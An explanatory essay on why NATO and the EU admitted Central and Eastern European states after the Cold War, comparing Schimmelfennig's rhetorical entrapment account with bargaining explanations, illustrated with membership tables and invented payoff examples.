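# Rhetorical entrapment and socialization as explanations for NATO and EU enlargement

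## How NATO and the EU grew, and why it was a puzzle

After the Cold War, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the European Union (EU) admitted formerly communist states of Central and Eastern Europe, a process known as eastern enlargement. NATO is a military alliance of European and North American states. The EU is an economic and political union with a single market, a shared budget and a large body of common law. Fourteen formerly communist states have joined NATO since 1999, and eleven of them have also joined the EU since 2004. Many existing members' governments had reasons to keep them out, and each held a veto. Political scientists still disagree about why the new members were admitted.

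One school starts from the values that members professed. Rhetorical entrapment occurs when an actor must go along with a policy it dislikes because opposing it would contradict those values. Socialization occurs when actors take on a community's norms, either by learning to play a role or by coming to believe in those norms. The rival school explains enlargement as the result of bargaining, which depended on members' interests, their relative power, and compensation for those who stood to lose.

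### The two clubs in 1989

When the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the EU's predecessor, the European Community, had twelve members: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and West Germany. NATO had sixteen members, which were all of these except Ireland, plus Canada, Iceland, Norway, Türkiye and the United States.

Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) recall in *Evaluating NATO enlargement* that it was far from obvious that NATO would outlive the communist threat it existed to counter. Some expected it to become a loose political forum. Yet policymakers from Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland were asking about membership by the start of 1990. In the Community, too, the candidates (states that seek membership, whether or not the organisation has recognised their bid) made the first move, rather than the incumbents (existing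 members).

### How a state gets in

Article 49 of the EU's founding treaty (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) allows any European state that respects the Union's values to apply. The Council, made up of member governments' ministers, must approve the application unanimously after consulting the European Commission (the EU's executive) and obtaining the European Parliament's consent. The terms of entry are set out in a treaty between the candidate and the member states, which all of them must ratify.

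In practice, a candidate faces the unanimity rule more often than that. According to the Council of the EU's *How EU enlargement works*, all members must also agree before formal negotiations open, and the Council generally decides all enlargement matters by unanimity. In December 2025, only 26 of the 27 members backed the yearly conclusions on enlargement, but the Danish presidency of the Council issued them anyway.

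NATO has a shorter rule, Article 10 of *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), under which the members "may, by unanimous agreement, invite" any other European state able to further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the area. The invited state then holds two rounds of talks with NATO, the first on political and military matters and the second on money, secrecy and law. It sends a letter of intent with a timetable for reforms, the allies sign a protocol, and each ally ratifies the protocol in its own way. According to NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024), the United States needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate to ratify, while Britain needs no formal vote in parliament.

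The EU treaty lets outside states apply for membership and the NATO treaty lets existing members invite new ones, but neither gives a candidate a right to enter. A reluctant member, meaning an incumbent that expects to lose from an enlargement, can block it alone by withholding consent. The later sections therefore focus much more on governments that disliked enlargement than on those that wanted it.

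### The enlargements

The membership counts below follow Eurostat's *Glossary: EU enlargements* (2021) for the Community and the EU, and NATO's list of members (2024) for the alliance.

| Date | Club | New members | Members afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | EC | Britain, Denmark, Ireland | 9 |
| January 1981 | EC | Greece | 10 |
| May 1982 | NATO | Spain | 16 |
| January 1986 | EC | Portugal, Spain | 12 |
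| January 1995 | EU | Austria, Finland, Sweden | 15 |
| March 1999 | NATO | Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 19 |
| March 2004 | NATO | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 26 |
| May 2004 | EU | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | 25 |
| January 2007 | EU | Bulgaria, Romania | 27 |
| April 2009 | NATO | Albania, Croatia | 28 |
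| July 2013 | EU | Croatia | 28 |
| June 2017 | NATO | Montenegro | 29 |
| March 2020 | NATO | North Macedonia | 30 |
| April 2023 | NATO | Finland | 31 |
| March 2024 | NATO | Sweden | 32 |

A list of accessions leaves out two changes. German reunification in October 1990 brought the territory of East Germany into both organizations without adding a member state, and Britain's departure in 2020 took the EU back to 27 members.

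Croatia is still the EU's newest member, and Montenegro may be the next. Negotiators split EU law into chapters and close them one by one. Talks with Montenegro on taxation and regional policy provisionally closed on 19 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) counted ten chapters left. Albania, Moldova and Ukraine were also negotiating at the start of December, according to the same outlet's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026).

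### What a new member costs the old ones

In the EU, the most visible cost of enlargement was financial. During the 1990s, around 80 percent of the Community's budget went to the Common Agricultural Policy, which supports farmers, and the structural policies, which support poorer regions. The eastern candidates were poor and agricultural. Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) cites an estimate that their combined output equaled 3 percent of the Community's gross national product, while their productive land equaled 44 percent of the Community's and their farm production 30 percent. If the rules had stayed the same, the budget would have had to grow by between 20 percent and two-thirds, depending on the estimate. The main net contributors fiercely opposed a higher spending ceiling. The alternative was to reform the two policies and pay less to existing recipients, above all Spain,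 Greece, Portugal and Ireland.

Those same less developed members also faced competition from the candidates, which specialised as they did in farming, textiles, leather and metalworking. Richer states on the eastern border worried instead about migration from countries with high unemployment and much lower wages, though the Community had always restricted the movement of workers more than the movement of goods.

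Each new member also gets a vote, which dilutes the voting power of existing members. France in particular had reason to fear that the new members would side with Germany, and Schimmelfennig writes that this fear is the standard explanation for French reluctance.

NATO members share a duty of defence rather than a farm policy. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each must assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each ally chooses how to respond, so the duty is looser than people often suppose. It could still draw the allies into war, and that risk depends heavily on where a new member lies. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson recount that critics in the 1990s complained that enlargement would oblige the allies to defend states of doubtful strategic value and would antagonise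 Russia.

Admission is also hard to undo. The North Atlantic Treaty allows a member to leave on a year's notice but has no clause for expelling one. In the EU, a government that reformed to get in may lose interest in reform once it is a member. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was still proposing "stronger post-accession safeguards" to keep new members to their commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement gains momentum as 'finish line' in sight for Montenegro talks* (2026).

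### The cheaper arrangements

Neither club had to choose between full membership and nothing. Both had built something in between.

The Community offered association, a treaty link that gives an outsider trade or cooperation without a vote, full subsidies or a promise of membership. It proposed such treaties, known as Europe Agreements, in early 1990. The candidates pressed for a reference to membership, and the text recognised accession as the associates' final objective but not as the Community's. The first agreements date from December 1991 and came into force in February 1994.

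The terms of association favored the existing members. The Community opened its market for industrial goods quickly, and faster than it asked the associates to open theirs. But it kept the right to reimpose protection and made exceptions for agriculture, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the sectors where the associates could compete. During the negotiations, Portugal blocked further opening in textiles, France vetoed any concession on beef, and Spain held up a deal on steel. Central and Eastern Europe ended up with a lasting trade deficit with the Community. The associates had no say in its decisions and no right to its agricultural or regional funds.

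French leaders also suggested other substitutes for membership. President François Mitterrand proposed a "European Confederation" and Prime Minister Édouard Balladur a "Stability Pact". There was also talk of a "membership light" that would leave out the expensive policies. Some leaders still want an arrangement between association and membership. At the forum where von der Leyen spoke in 2026, she and António Costa, the president of the European Council, both backed "gradual integration", which would give candidates access to parts of the single market before they join. They presented it as a step toward membership rather than a substitute for it.

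NATO's counterpart was the Partnership for Peace, which began in 1994. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson explain that it was originally designed to give Eastern European states and Russia institutional ties to the alliance without full membership. The Pentagon favoured this approach, as did the State Department officials who dealt with Russia. A state could also remain a partner without seeking membership, as Finland and Sweden did from 1994 until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed their minds.

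### The Copenhagen criteria

The Community moved past association, at least on paper, in June 1993. Its heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council in Copenhagen, agreed that the associated countries that so wished would become members. The summary of the meeting by the European Council (1993) has them joining "as soon as they satisfy the requisite political and economic conditions". Those conditions, now called the Copenhagen criteria, are:

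- stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights, and respect for and protection of minorities;
- a functioning market economy, with the capacity to cope with competition and market forces inside the Union;
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the whole body of EU law and the aims of political, economic and monetary union.

Besides the three criteria, the Union also considers its own capacity to absorb new members without losing momentum. A candidate can work on the criteria but can do nothing about that capacity, so existing members have some room to delay a country that has done everything they asked.

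NATO followed with its *Study on NATO Enlargement* in 1995. It expected candidates to have a democratic system with a market economy, treat minorities fairly, commit to settling conflicts peacefully, keep the armed forces under civilian control, and be able and willing to contribute to the alliance's operations. Both lists mostly describe what kind of state a candidate has to be, and neither includes a test of whether admitting it would benefit existing members.

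### The puzzle

Most members of the Community preferred association to full membership for the eastern candidates. Schimmelfennig counts only Britain, Denmark and Germany among the twelve as early advocates of a firm commitment to enlargement; he calls these the "drivers" and the other nine the "brakemen". Association gave the nine access to eastern markets while protecting their farmers, weaker industries and subsidies. The candidates could hardly force them to offer more, because the EU accounted for roughly 40 to 65 percent of most candidates' total trade, while the whole region accounted for an average of no more than 5 percent of the members' external trade. Any of the nine could have said no to enlargement. Yet the commitment of 1993 held, and in March 1998 the EU opened accession negotiations with five of the candidates before anyone could calculate what the necessary reforms would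 cost each member. The puzzle is why the nine agreed to full membership when they preferred association, which was cheaper.

NATO's enlargement is less puzzling because the United States, by far the strongest ally, came to want it and pushed for it, so power is a plausible explanation. Western European support was lukewarm outside a circle of German security officials around Defence Minister Volker Rühe, and France saw enlargement as a threat to the Community's plans for its own foreign and security policy. It remains puzzling why the United States moved beyond the Partnership for Peace, which it had proposed and which cost it much less, and why no reluctant ally used its veto when the alliance invited the first three states in 1997.

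### Consequences and appropriateness

The competing answers come from two broad traditions in the study of international relations. Rationalism assumes that governments know what they want, compare their options and pick the one that serves them best. Their preferences may come from trade, security or domestic politics, but they exist before negotiations start. Constructivism holds that what governments want depends partly on how they see themselves and on the rules of the community they belong to. Schimmelfennig calls the version that concerns him "sociological institutionalism".

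The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen gave the two corresponding styles of action their usual names. An actor following a logic of consequences asks what it will gain or lose, while one following a logic of appropriateness asks what someone in its position ought to do. Immanuel Kant's example of the shopkeeper illustrates the difference. Two shopkeepers may both charge every customer the same fair price, one because cheating would ruin the business and the other because honesty requires it.

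The rationalist and sociological traditions differ on how much shared values matter to enlargement. Schimmelfennig argues that on the rationalist account, common values are at best a necessary condition for admission. A group of democracies would find a dictatorship troublesome as a member, but it would not admit a state merely for being democratic, because admission must also bring some gain. On the sociological account, shared values are both necessary and sufficient, so a European state that reliably keeps to the community's liberal norms is entitled to join, even if this costs the others money. His own position borrows from both, treating governments as self-interested but obliged to justify themselves by common standards.

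### What could settle it

Researchers have studied the question using summit conclusions and treaty texts, declassified memoranda, interviews and fieldwork among officials, statistical comparisons of which countries joined and when, survey experiments, and cases in which a veto held. Motives are hard to observe with any of these methods. A government that has come to believe in enlargement, one that dislikes it but cannot say so, and one that has been well compensated for its consent will all cast the same vote, and will probably give much the same speech afterwards.

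Schimmelfennig compared the ten associated states on ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. The five that the EU chose first for negotiations (the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia) all had the best possible score for political rights and the second-best for civil liberties, in line with the EU's own members. Four of the five left waiting scored worse on political rights. This fits the sociological account well, but a rationalist would also expect existing members to prefer stable democracies, because they make easier partners. Lithuania is harder for the sociological account to explain, because it had the same scores as the chosen five and still had to wait. The Commission's opinion pointed to its weak economy.

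## The bargaining explanation

The eastern candidates rewrote much of their law to suit the EU and then agreed to join on worse financial terms than earlier poor newcomers had received. Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, argue that this imbalance resulted from bargaining in which governments on both sides pursued their economic and security interests, and the candidates gave up more because they had more to gain.

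### The side that gains more concedes more

The central idea of the bargaining explanation is asymmetrical interdependence, a term borrowed from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Two states are interdependent when each benefits from dealing with the other, and the relationship is asymmetrical when one benefits more. In a negotiation, each government compares the deal on offer with what it would have if the talks failed. A government that would suffer badly from failure will keep making concessions to avoid it, while one that could accept failure can wait. Most of the concessions therefore come from the side that gains most from the agreement.

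As a result, the country that gains most often feels cheated. In the 1950s the Dutch foreign minister was the first to propose the customs union central to the Treaty of Rome, which founded the Community, and the Netherlands gained more from it per head than any other country. The Dutch also had to make the largest concessions, and their politicians and public attacked the treaty viciously. France got almost everything it asked for, because until the last moment it might really have refused to ratify.

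The incumbents had bargaining power in this sense because they could carry on without the candidates, so they did not have to make threats. In a longer version of the paper, Moravcsik and Vachudova distinguish this power from threats of sanctions or force, which they think would not be credible within the EU.

The size of the candidates' economies gives a rough idea of how easily the incumbents could do so. Moravcsik and Vachudova compare gross national product (GNP) in each round of enlargement:

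| Candidates | Their GNP as a share of the members' | Their GNP per head as a share of the members' |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Denmark, Ireland (1973) | 20% | 79% |
| Greece (1981) | 2% | 48% |
| Portugal, Spain (1986) | 7% | 42% |
| Austria, Finland, Sweden (1995) | 8% | 115% |
| The first five eastern candidates | 3% | 20% |
| All ten eastern candidates, Cyprus and Malta | 5% | 14% |

The eastern candidates' combined economy was roughly as large relative to that of the fifteen EU members as Mexico's was relative to that of the United States. Apart from Greece, which joined alone, no earlier group of entrants had such a small economy relative to the existing members'.

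Earlier candidates had also given up their special requests one by one. Britain was relatively poor when it joined in 1973, yet it became a large net contributor to the budget. Richer candidates such as Austria, Finland and Sweden did little better. They at first wanted better market access with fewer obligations, but ended up taking on full membership.

### What the members stood to gain

This explains why the candidates accepted hard terms, but not why fifteen governments with vetoes let them in. Moravcsik and Vachudova answer that the members gained too, though less. They cite a forecast by the economists Richard Baldwin, Joseph Francois and Richard Portes that enlargement would bring the fifteen members about €10 billion in the long run, considerably more than the newcomers would cost the EU budget. The newcomers would gain between €23 billion and €50 billion. Since their combined economies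 were at most 5 percent the size of the members', their gain in proportion to output was more than forty times the members' gain.

The members also limited what they gave the newcomers. They capped budget payments at 4 percent of the newcomers' gross domestic product (GDP), phased in farm subsidies slowly, and made the new citizens wait up to seven years for the right to work anywhere in the Union. Portugal, by comparison, had once received structural funds worth 8 percent of its GDP. Moravcsik and Vachudova point out that a transfer of 4 percent would look extraordinarily generous in almost any other setting, and the candidates had no better offer.

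They allow that idealism played some part, but argue that it required little sacrifice from existing members. The newcomers were too small to change the EU much, and they brought 100 million consumers in fast-growing economies. Association had already opened most industrial trade without much harm to sensitive sectors such as steel and textiles, so members had little left to fear from industrial competition. "Rhetorical idealism can flourish when the impact is marginal," they write. On this view, it hardly matters whether the speeches about a united Europe were sincere, because governments would have stopped making them if enlargement had required large sacrifices.

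That claim is difficult to test on eastern enlargement alone, where values and the members' overall interest pointed the same way. A better test would be a candidate that clearly met the standards but whose admission would clearly leave the members worse off overall. The evidence for the argument also gives little indication of whether a member such as Portugal, whose veto counted as much as Germany's, would gain. The €10 billion forecast is for the fifteen members together, and Moravcsik and Vachudova also report a prediction that Germany and Austria would see the largest permanent increases in GDP.

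In *Divide and Conquer*, Ellison (2005) also explains enlargement by bargaining, but thinks that Moravcsik and Vachudova understate both the old members' gains and the burdens on the newcomers. Ellison interviewed senior officials in Hungary, and a few in the Czech Republic, who had worked on the membership negotiations. Each candidate negotiated separately with the Commission and competed with the others for a place in the first group, so they never formed a common front. The officials repeatedly said that they had accepted unsatisfactory terms because they feared exclusion and hoped to improve things after joining.

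Ellison is also suspicious of reforms that look like pure gifts to the candidates. Western firms, for example, pressed for the candidates to adopt EU environmental law, which put eastern competitors under the same rules and created a market for western environmental technology. Ellison doubts that the newcomers gained economically at all. If so, it is easier to explain why the members agreed to enlargement but harder to explain why the candidates did. Ellison suggests that people in the candidate countries also valued membership as a guarantee of democracy and for the freedom to live elsewhere in Europe, so "interests" can include much more than money.

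### Discriminatory membership

Fifteen member governments can gain from an enlargement as a group even if one of them loses, and under unanimity that one can block it. In *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009), Christina Schneider builds a theory on this problem, arguing that enlargement creates relative winners and relative losers among existing members. The relative losers can delay admission, in principle forever, so the winners have to take their demands seriously. The members and the candidate then bargain over the terms until every member prefers admission to further delay.

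Someone has to compensate the incumbents who would lose from enlargement. The newcomer can do so through discriminatory membership, in which it enters with some rights withheld for a time and part of its gain goes to those incumbents. Alternatively, incumbents who favour enlargement can pay the reluctant ones themselves.

The entry of Spain and Portugal in 1986 involved both. Spain had 17,000 fishing boats, more than all the existing members combined. France and Ireland feared for their own fleets and asked for limits on Spanish catches for at least ten years. During the dispute, French and Irish patrol boats fired on Spanish trawlers that were fishing illegally, and Spanish fishermen burned foreign lorries. Spain rejected a transitional arrangement in 1984 but later accepted one that kept it partly outside the common fisheries policy for seven to ten years. Greece worried that two more poor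 members would draw away its regional funds and withheld approval until the Community offered extra money through the Integrated Mediterranean Programs. Germany, which expected to gain from the enlargement, agreed to pay more into the budget to make this possible.

Suppose a club has a nearby member and a distant member, and a candidate already has an association agreement with the club. The numbers, which are invented, are what each party gets from each arrangement.

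| | Nearby member | Distant member | Candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Admission with full rights | 7 | −2 | 12 | 17 |
| Admission without some subsidies | 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

Admission with full rights more than doubles the total, but the distant member would fall from 1 to −2, so it refuses. Now suppose the candidate gives up subsidies worth 4 to it, and the benefit goes to the distant member. The candidate still has 8, well above the 3 it gets from association, and the distant member has 2, compared with 1 under association, so all three now prefer admission.

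Any payment between 3 and 9 would work as well as 4, because the distant member needs more than 3 to be better off than under association and the candidate can afford anything less than 9. The nearby member could not buy the distant member's consent alone, because it gains only 3 from admission and would have to pay more than that. The candidate therefore has to contribute here, even though it is the poorest party.

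Bargaining cannot make every enlargement acceptable to all parties. If admission produced a total below 8, no division of it could leave all three better off than under association. The same condition appears in the abstract of Schneider's book, according to which enlargement goes ahead despite such conflicts if its overall gains can be redistributed to make up for the losses.

The example also assumes that whatever the candidate gives up is worth as much to the distant member as to the candidate. That is roughly true of budget money, but less obviously true of a ban on foreign workers, which may hurt the workers more than it helps anyone else.

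Temporary limits on a newcomer's rights can be enough to win members' agreement because governments care more about the next few years than about the distant future. If a member can enjoy the benefits of enlargement now and put off the drawbacks for seven or ten years, the deal looks better when it votes. The newcomer still gets full rights eventually.

Members close to the candidates can lose from enlargement, although they gain in the example. Pluemper and Schneider (2007) argue in *Discriminatory EU Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains* that enlargement is most likely to hurt members that profit from EU transfers and members near candidates with much higher unemployment. Germany supported eastern enlargement early on, but German workers feared competition from cheap labour, and the government, facing elections, insisted on limits before the talks could proceed.

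Candidates are usually in a weak position, but Schneider finds that members discriminate against them, by limiting their rights, only when an enlargement creates conflict between members and newcomers over who gets what. Schneider tests the theory statistically in *Enlargement Processes and Distributional Conflicts* (2007) and adds that the outcome also depends on the candidate's bargaining power and on whether the members can find compensation elsewhere.

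### The suasion game

Without compensation, the distant member in the example would stay with association, and the others would have to accept it. Game theorists call this a suasion game. One side does best by cooperating whatever the other side decides, and the other side knows this and picks the arrangement that suits it. The first side can only try to change the other's mind with threats or inducements.

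Suppose everyone gets 0 if there is no agreement. The candidate would prefer admission, which is worth 12 to it, but both it and the nearby member will accept association, which is worth 3 to the candidate, if the alternative is nothing. Any threat to reject association would be a bluff, so the distant member can ignore it, offer association and keep its payoff of 1.

Schimmelfennig thinks that in 1990 and 1991 neither the candidates nor the members that favoured enlargement had the bargaining power to secure it. The candidates could not threaten to close their markets, because that would have hurt them more than the Community. The members that favoured enlargement could not threaten to form a separate union with the east, because even Germany had far more at stake inside the Community. Both groups accepted the most that the reluctant members would offer. Bargaining theory therefore predicts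 association, which is what the candidates first got. Schimmelfennig's disagreement with the theory starts with what the members did next.

In a suasion game, the side that can more easily do without the other's cooperation has the stronger position, even if it is the smaller side. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, describes the United States as the losing side of such a game in NATO, where it was by far the strongest ally and paid a disproportionate share of the costs. Martin also noted that NATO, unsure whether the new eastern governments were reliable, was insisting on bilateral arrangements with them instead of formally bringing them in. The alliance changed this position only five years later, with American power behind the change.

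### Stability as a benefit

Members might also want stable neighbours, a benefit that trade and budget figures leave out. A collapsing state can send refugees, crime and perhaps war across its borders, and governments may be willing to pay to prevent this. Lars Skålnes put geopolitics at the centre of a chapter on eastern enlargement. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, in *The politics of EU enlargement* (2005), list that chapter with Moravcsik and Vachudova's work among studies of the EU's decision. Vachudova, in *EU Leverage and National Interests in the Balkans* (2014), writes that the EU's aim in the mid-1990s was "to import a buffer of well-functioning democracies".

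Members had reason to worry about instability. John O'Brennan, in *'Bringing Geopolitics Back In'*, counts 27 states in Europe in 1989 and 42 by 1992. Many of the new states had large minorities, and the wars in Yugoslavia suggested that similar conflicts might break out elsewhere. According to the European Democracy Hub, Austria and Germany, which were closest, backed enlargement partly to promote stability in neighbouring countries.

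This version offers a reason why members did not stop at association. Vachudova argues that association could not lock in reform, because governments made painful changes to gain membership and a trade agreement did not give them the same reason to keep going. In 2014, she found no stable, democratic and dependable partner among the countries on the EU's borders that had an association agreement but no prospect of membership. The comparison is suggestive, but the causation may partly run in the other direction. The EU was less likely to offer membership to countries that were already unstable or undemocratic, so some of them might have looked much the same with an offer.

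Schimmelfennig had already raised two objections to the stability argument. First, reforming governments could hardly threaten to let their own countries fall apart, since they wanted stability themselves. Second, the countries that exported instability were last in line for admission, whereas members who enlarged to gain stability would be expected to admit the least stable countries first.

Vachudova's account of the Western Balkans partly answers the second objection. The EU offered the region a prospect of membership in 1999, after the wars there, and she argues that the main attraction of candidates with such small economies is geopolitical. None of the six countries she discusses had joined by December 2026. But she also holds that the EU's leverage works well only before accession, so a long wait does not necessarily mean that members have lost interest. They may be getting much of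 what they want before the candidate joins.

Analysts disagree about how much weight governments gave to geopolitics. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), it stayed in the background in earlier enlargements, while economic interests determined progress. O'Brennan gives security a larger role but does not treat it as evidence for the bargaining explanation. In his reading, EU leaders used "security" to mean the spread of a community whose members do not fight one another because they share values and institutions. A speech about stability can therefore support either a bargaining explanation or one based on shared values.

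### Opening talks before settling the price

Schimmelfennig accepts that winners could, in principle, buy off losers, but objects that the EU opened accession talks before anyone knew the cost. A conference of the member governments in 1996 and 1997 had left the crucial questions undecided. The Commission's reform plan, Agenda 2000, faced strong opposition from interest groups and member governments. The net contributors also opposed higher spending, so large payments to the reluctant members looked unlikely. A government that cared only about its own costs and benefits should have asked what enlargement would cost before moving beyond association.

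Defenders of the bargaining explanation can reply that members did not need to know the exact cost of enlargement before opening talks. Vachudova writes that they "know that they can impose long transition periods" on the movement of workers, and lower budget transfers. The Spanish and Greek cases had shown how this worked. Opening talks did not oblige anyone to sign a treaty, and Schimmelfennig himself grants that each member could still veto the result. On this reading, members started negotiating to settle who would pay.

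Existing members had good reason to settle the terms before the newcomers joined, because membership shifts bargaining power to the newcomers. Two years after Britain joined, its government called a referendum on staying in, and France and Germany set up a regional fund that sent Britain substantial sums. The German politician Helmut Schmidt described this as a bribe covered only by swimming trunks labelled "regional policy". Moravcsik and Vachudova calculated that the next twelve newcomers would hold 108 of 345 votes in the Council, enough to block many decisions, and expected them to demand a larger share of the money.

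The terms the candidates accepted in 2002 fit this reply well. Ellison adds that explanations based on shared values seem unable to account for the shape of the final treaty. Still, we need evidence from the time to know what the Spanish or Portuguese government expected in 1993 or 1998, because terms agreed in 2002 cannot show this.

The reply also leaves unclear why a reluctant member would prefer admission to association. Cutting the newcomers' subsidies protects what that member already receives, but association protected that as well. To prefer admission, the member must get something that association could not give it, such as an extra payment of the kind Greece won, a better market for its exports, or a safer neighbourhood. Such a gain is much easier to identify for Germany than for the southern members. Vachudova herself reports, in a review of the first ten years, that Spain, Portugal,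 Italy and Greece suffered as investment that might have made them more competitive went east.

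## The rhetorical and socialization explanations

Spain and Portugal may never have come to prefer admitting countries over offering them association. On Schimmelfennig's account, they consented to enlargement despite still disliking it, because an open refusal would have contradicted what the Community's leaders had been saying about Europe for decades.

### How the trap works

Schimmelfennig assumes that governments are weakly socialized. Each one shares its community's values in a general way and would be glad to see them spread, but it still weighs what it stands to gain or lose from each decision. Such a government resembles a third shopkeeper, alongside Kant's two, who would happily overcharge a stranger but has put up a sign promising everyone the same fair price and has other customers in the shop.

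Rhetorical entrapment begins when members publicly commit themselves to a standard of legitimacy, the values and rules by which they judge which claims and actions are proper. From the 1950s, the Community's leaders described it as the core of a union open to the other free peoples of Europe. The offer required nothing of them during the Cold War, because no country behind the Iron Curtain could accept it. The theory applies whether or not they meant it.

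Someone with an interest in the outcome then bases a claim on that standard. This is rhetorical action, the strategic use of a community's values to argue for one's own interest. *From association to membership* (Schimmelfennig, 2009) treats it as the link between governments' initial selfish preferences and the rule-based result. Poland wanted to join and Germany wanted stable neighbours, and both could appeal to the ideal of a united Europe because it happened to match their interests. Portugal wanted to protect its textile makers and had no comparable ideal to appeal to.

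The claimants then compare words with conduct, and their own case with earlier ones. The association agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s had mentioned future membership, so the Central Europeans asked why theirs should not.

At this point the reluctant member faces a social penalty for opposing enlargement, rather than a legal or electoral one. A government that believes in the values feels ashamed, and one that does not still worries about its reputation among its partners. No court could order the Community to admit Poland, and no government had to fear losing an election over the issue, since Hungary and Poland were the only candidates whose admission had majority support in polls of the member countries.

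So the member stops objecting and votes for the policy, or lets it through, without liking it any better. Schimmelfennig calls this silencing and distinguishes it from persuasion, which would have changed the member's mind. He finds members' continued dislike of the policy in the hard bargaining over internal reforms and trade concessions, where they tried to recover some of what they expected to lose.

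The theory is awkward to test because it mainly predicts that people will not say certain things. Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence of the psychological effect, but argues that sincere and opportunistic arguments both have real consequences once made in public.

### Answering back

A member accused of hypocrisy can dispute the value itself, the honesty of whoever invokes it, or whether it supports the claim.

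The reluctant members could not credibly deny that Europe should be free and united, because their own place in the Community rested on that idea. Instead, they appealed to another value, integration, and argued that a wider Community would be harder to deepen. This was an effective reply to Britain, whose Conservative government seemed to want enlargement for exactly that reason. It did little to weaken the case made by Germany and the Commission, which had asked for widening and deepening together from the start.

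Attacks on the speaker also had limited use. Opponents of enlargement could question the democratic credentials of Vladimír Mečiar's government in Slovakia or Ion Iliescu's in Romania, but not those of Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa, who had resisted communist rule before becoming presidents of Czechoslovakia and Poland.

Reluctant members could then dispute only the link between the value and the candidates' claim. They could agree that the Community was open to European democracies but say that these candidates were not ready, which was true in the early 1990s. But the candidates' supporters were asking for a promise of eventual membership, and being unready was not a reason to refuse that. Saying "not yet" is also risky, because it gives the candidate conditions to meet and implies admission once they are met. Sjursen (2001), in *Why Expand?*, notices a similar limit in arguments about money.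 Members treated cost as a legitimate reason to delay enlargement, but did not use it as a reason to refuse.

### Where it should and should not work

Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, debate how far the theory travels, with a reply from Schimmelfennig himself. He expects entrapment where three conditions hold:

- The community's standard is clear and internally consistent. A vague standard, or one that contradicts itself, gives a reluctant member room to reinterpret it.
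- The members are committed to the community, or at least want its approval. A leader who does not mind being called a bad European has nothing to fear from the charge.
- The standard covers the issue at hand, which is easiest to show when the issue touches the community's identity. Membership is a favourable case, because deciding who may join is close to deciding what the club is for. A quota for beef is not.

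Shaming members into admitting a country is much harder when the country falls short of the standard, and Schimmelfennig thinks this weakened rhetorical entrapment after 2005.

Publicity can strengthen or weaken rhetorical entrapment, depending on the audience. Sjursen borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's phrase "the civilising force of hypocrisy" to describe how an audience makes speakers hide their base motives, after which they find it harder not to act on the better ones they have professed. But a domestic audience can have the opposite effect, because a government that fears its own voters is harder to shame in Brussels. In 2005 French voters rejected a proposed EU constitution after a campaign that showed enlargement had become a contested issue in mass politics.

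Sandra Lavenex raises the case of refugees. EU members have committed themselves to protecting people fleeing persecution, through the 1951 Geneva Convention and their own laws. They have also invested heavily in stopping such people from reaching a place where they can claim asylum. Lavenex calls this "organized hypocrisy", in which members keep professing commitments that their policies don't follow. If human rights are central to the members' identity, one would expect rhetorical entrapment here too.

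Schimmelfennig answers that the community in question consists of states, and that the EU's part of it is European. Its members owe refugees legal protection, but not the treatment they owe current or future members. This answer is consistent, but it narrows the theory considerably. Governments have evidently tolerated this contradiction, so exposing an inconsistency is not always enough to change what they do.

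### What refusal has to cost

In the earlier invented example, moving from association (1) to admission with full rights (−2) leaves the distant member 3 worse off. Entrapment does not reduce that loss, but it adds a penalty for refusing. If the member would lose more than 3 in standing by refusing, it consents without compensation.

Subsidies and shame can also work together. Suppose the others offer a member subsidies worth 2, and refusing would lower its standing by 1.5. Neither is enough alone, but together they come to 3.5 and the member agrees. Shame can therefore reduce the subsidy needed to win consent.

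Embarrassment is unlikely to impose a penalty above 3. If the candidates had demanded full admission in 1990, when the penalty for refusing might have been only 1, a member would have refused. The candidates and their supporters made more progress by asking for less at each step. Schimmelfennig observes that the steps were usually small or imposed no immediate burden, which made them hard to reject, and that members expected not to have to honour the commitment for a long time. Each time members agreed, they made a later refusal look worse.

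The next table puts numbers on this, again invented. The expected loss is the chance that consent ends in admission, multiplied by 3.

| What the member is asked to do | Chance that consent ends in admission | Expected loss from consenting | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise membership to states that meet the conditions | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Open accession talks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Approve the accession treaty | 1 | 3 | 4 |

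At each step, the member expects to lose less by consenting than by refusing, so it agrees three times and ends up with the full loss of 3. If it had foreseen the whole path, it would have refused at the first step and lost only 1. The mechanism therefore seems to work only if members are short-sighted or care far less about a distant loss than about immediate embarrassment.

Moderate discounting is enough. Suppose the member knows for certain that admission will follow eleven years after the first step and six years after the second, roughly the gaps from the Copenhagen promise of 1993 and the opening of talks in 1998 to the accessions of 2004. If each year of delay reduces the weight it gives to a loss by a tenth, the loss of 3 counts as about 0.9 at the first step and about 1.6 at the second. Both are less than what the member would lose by refusing at the time, so it would go along even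 with perfect foresight. The same impatience makes temporary limits on newcomers attractive in Schneider's bargaining theory.

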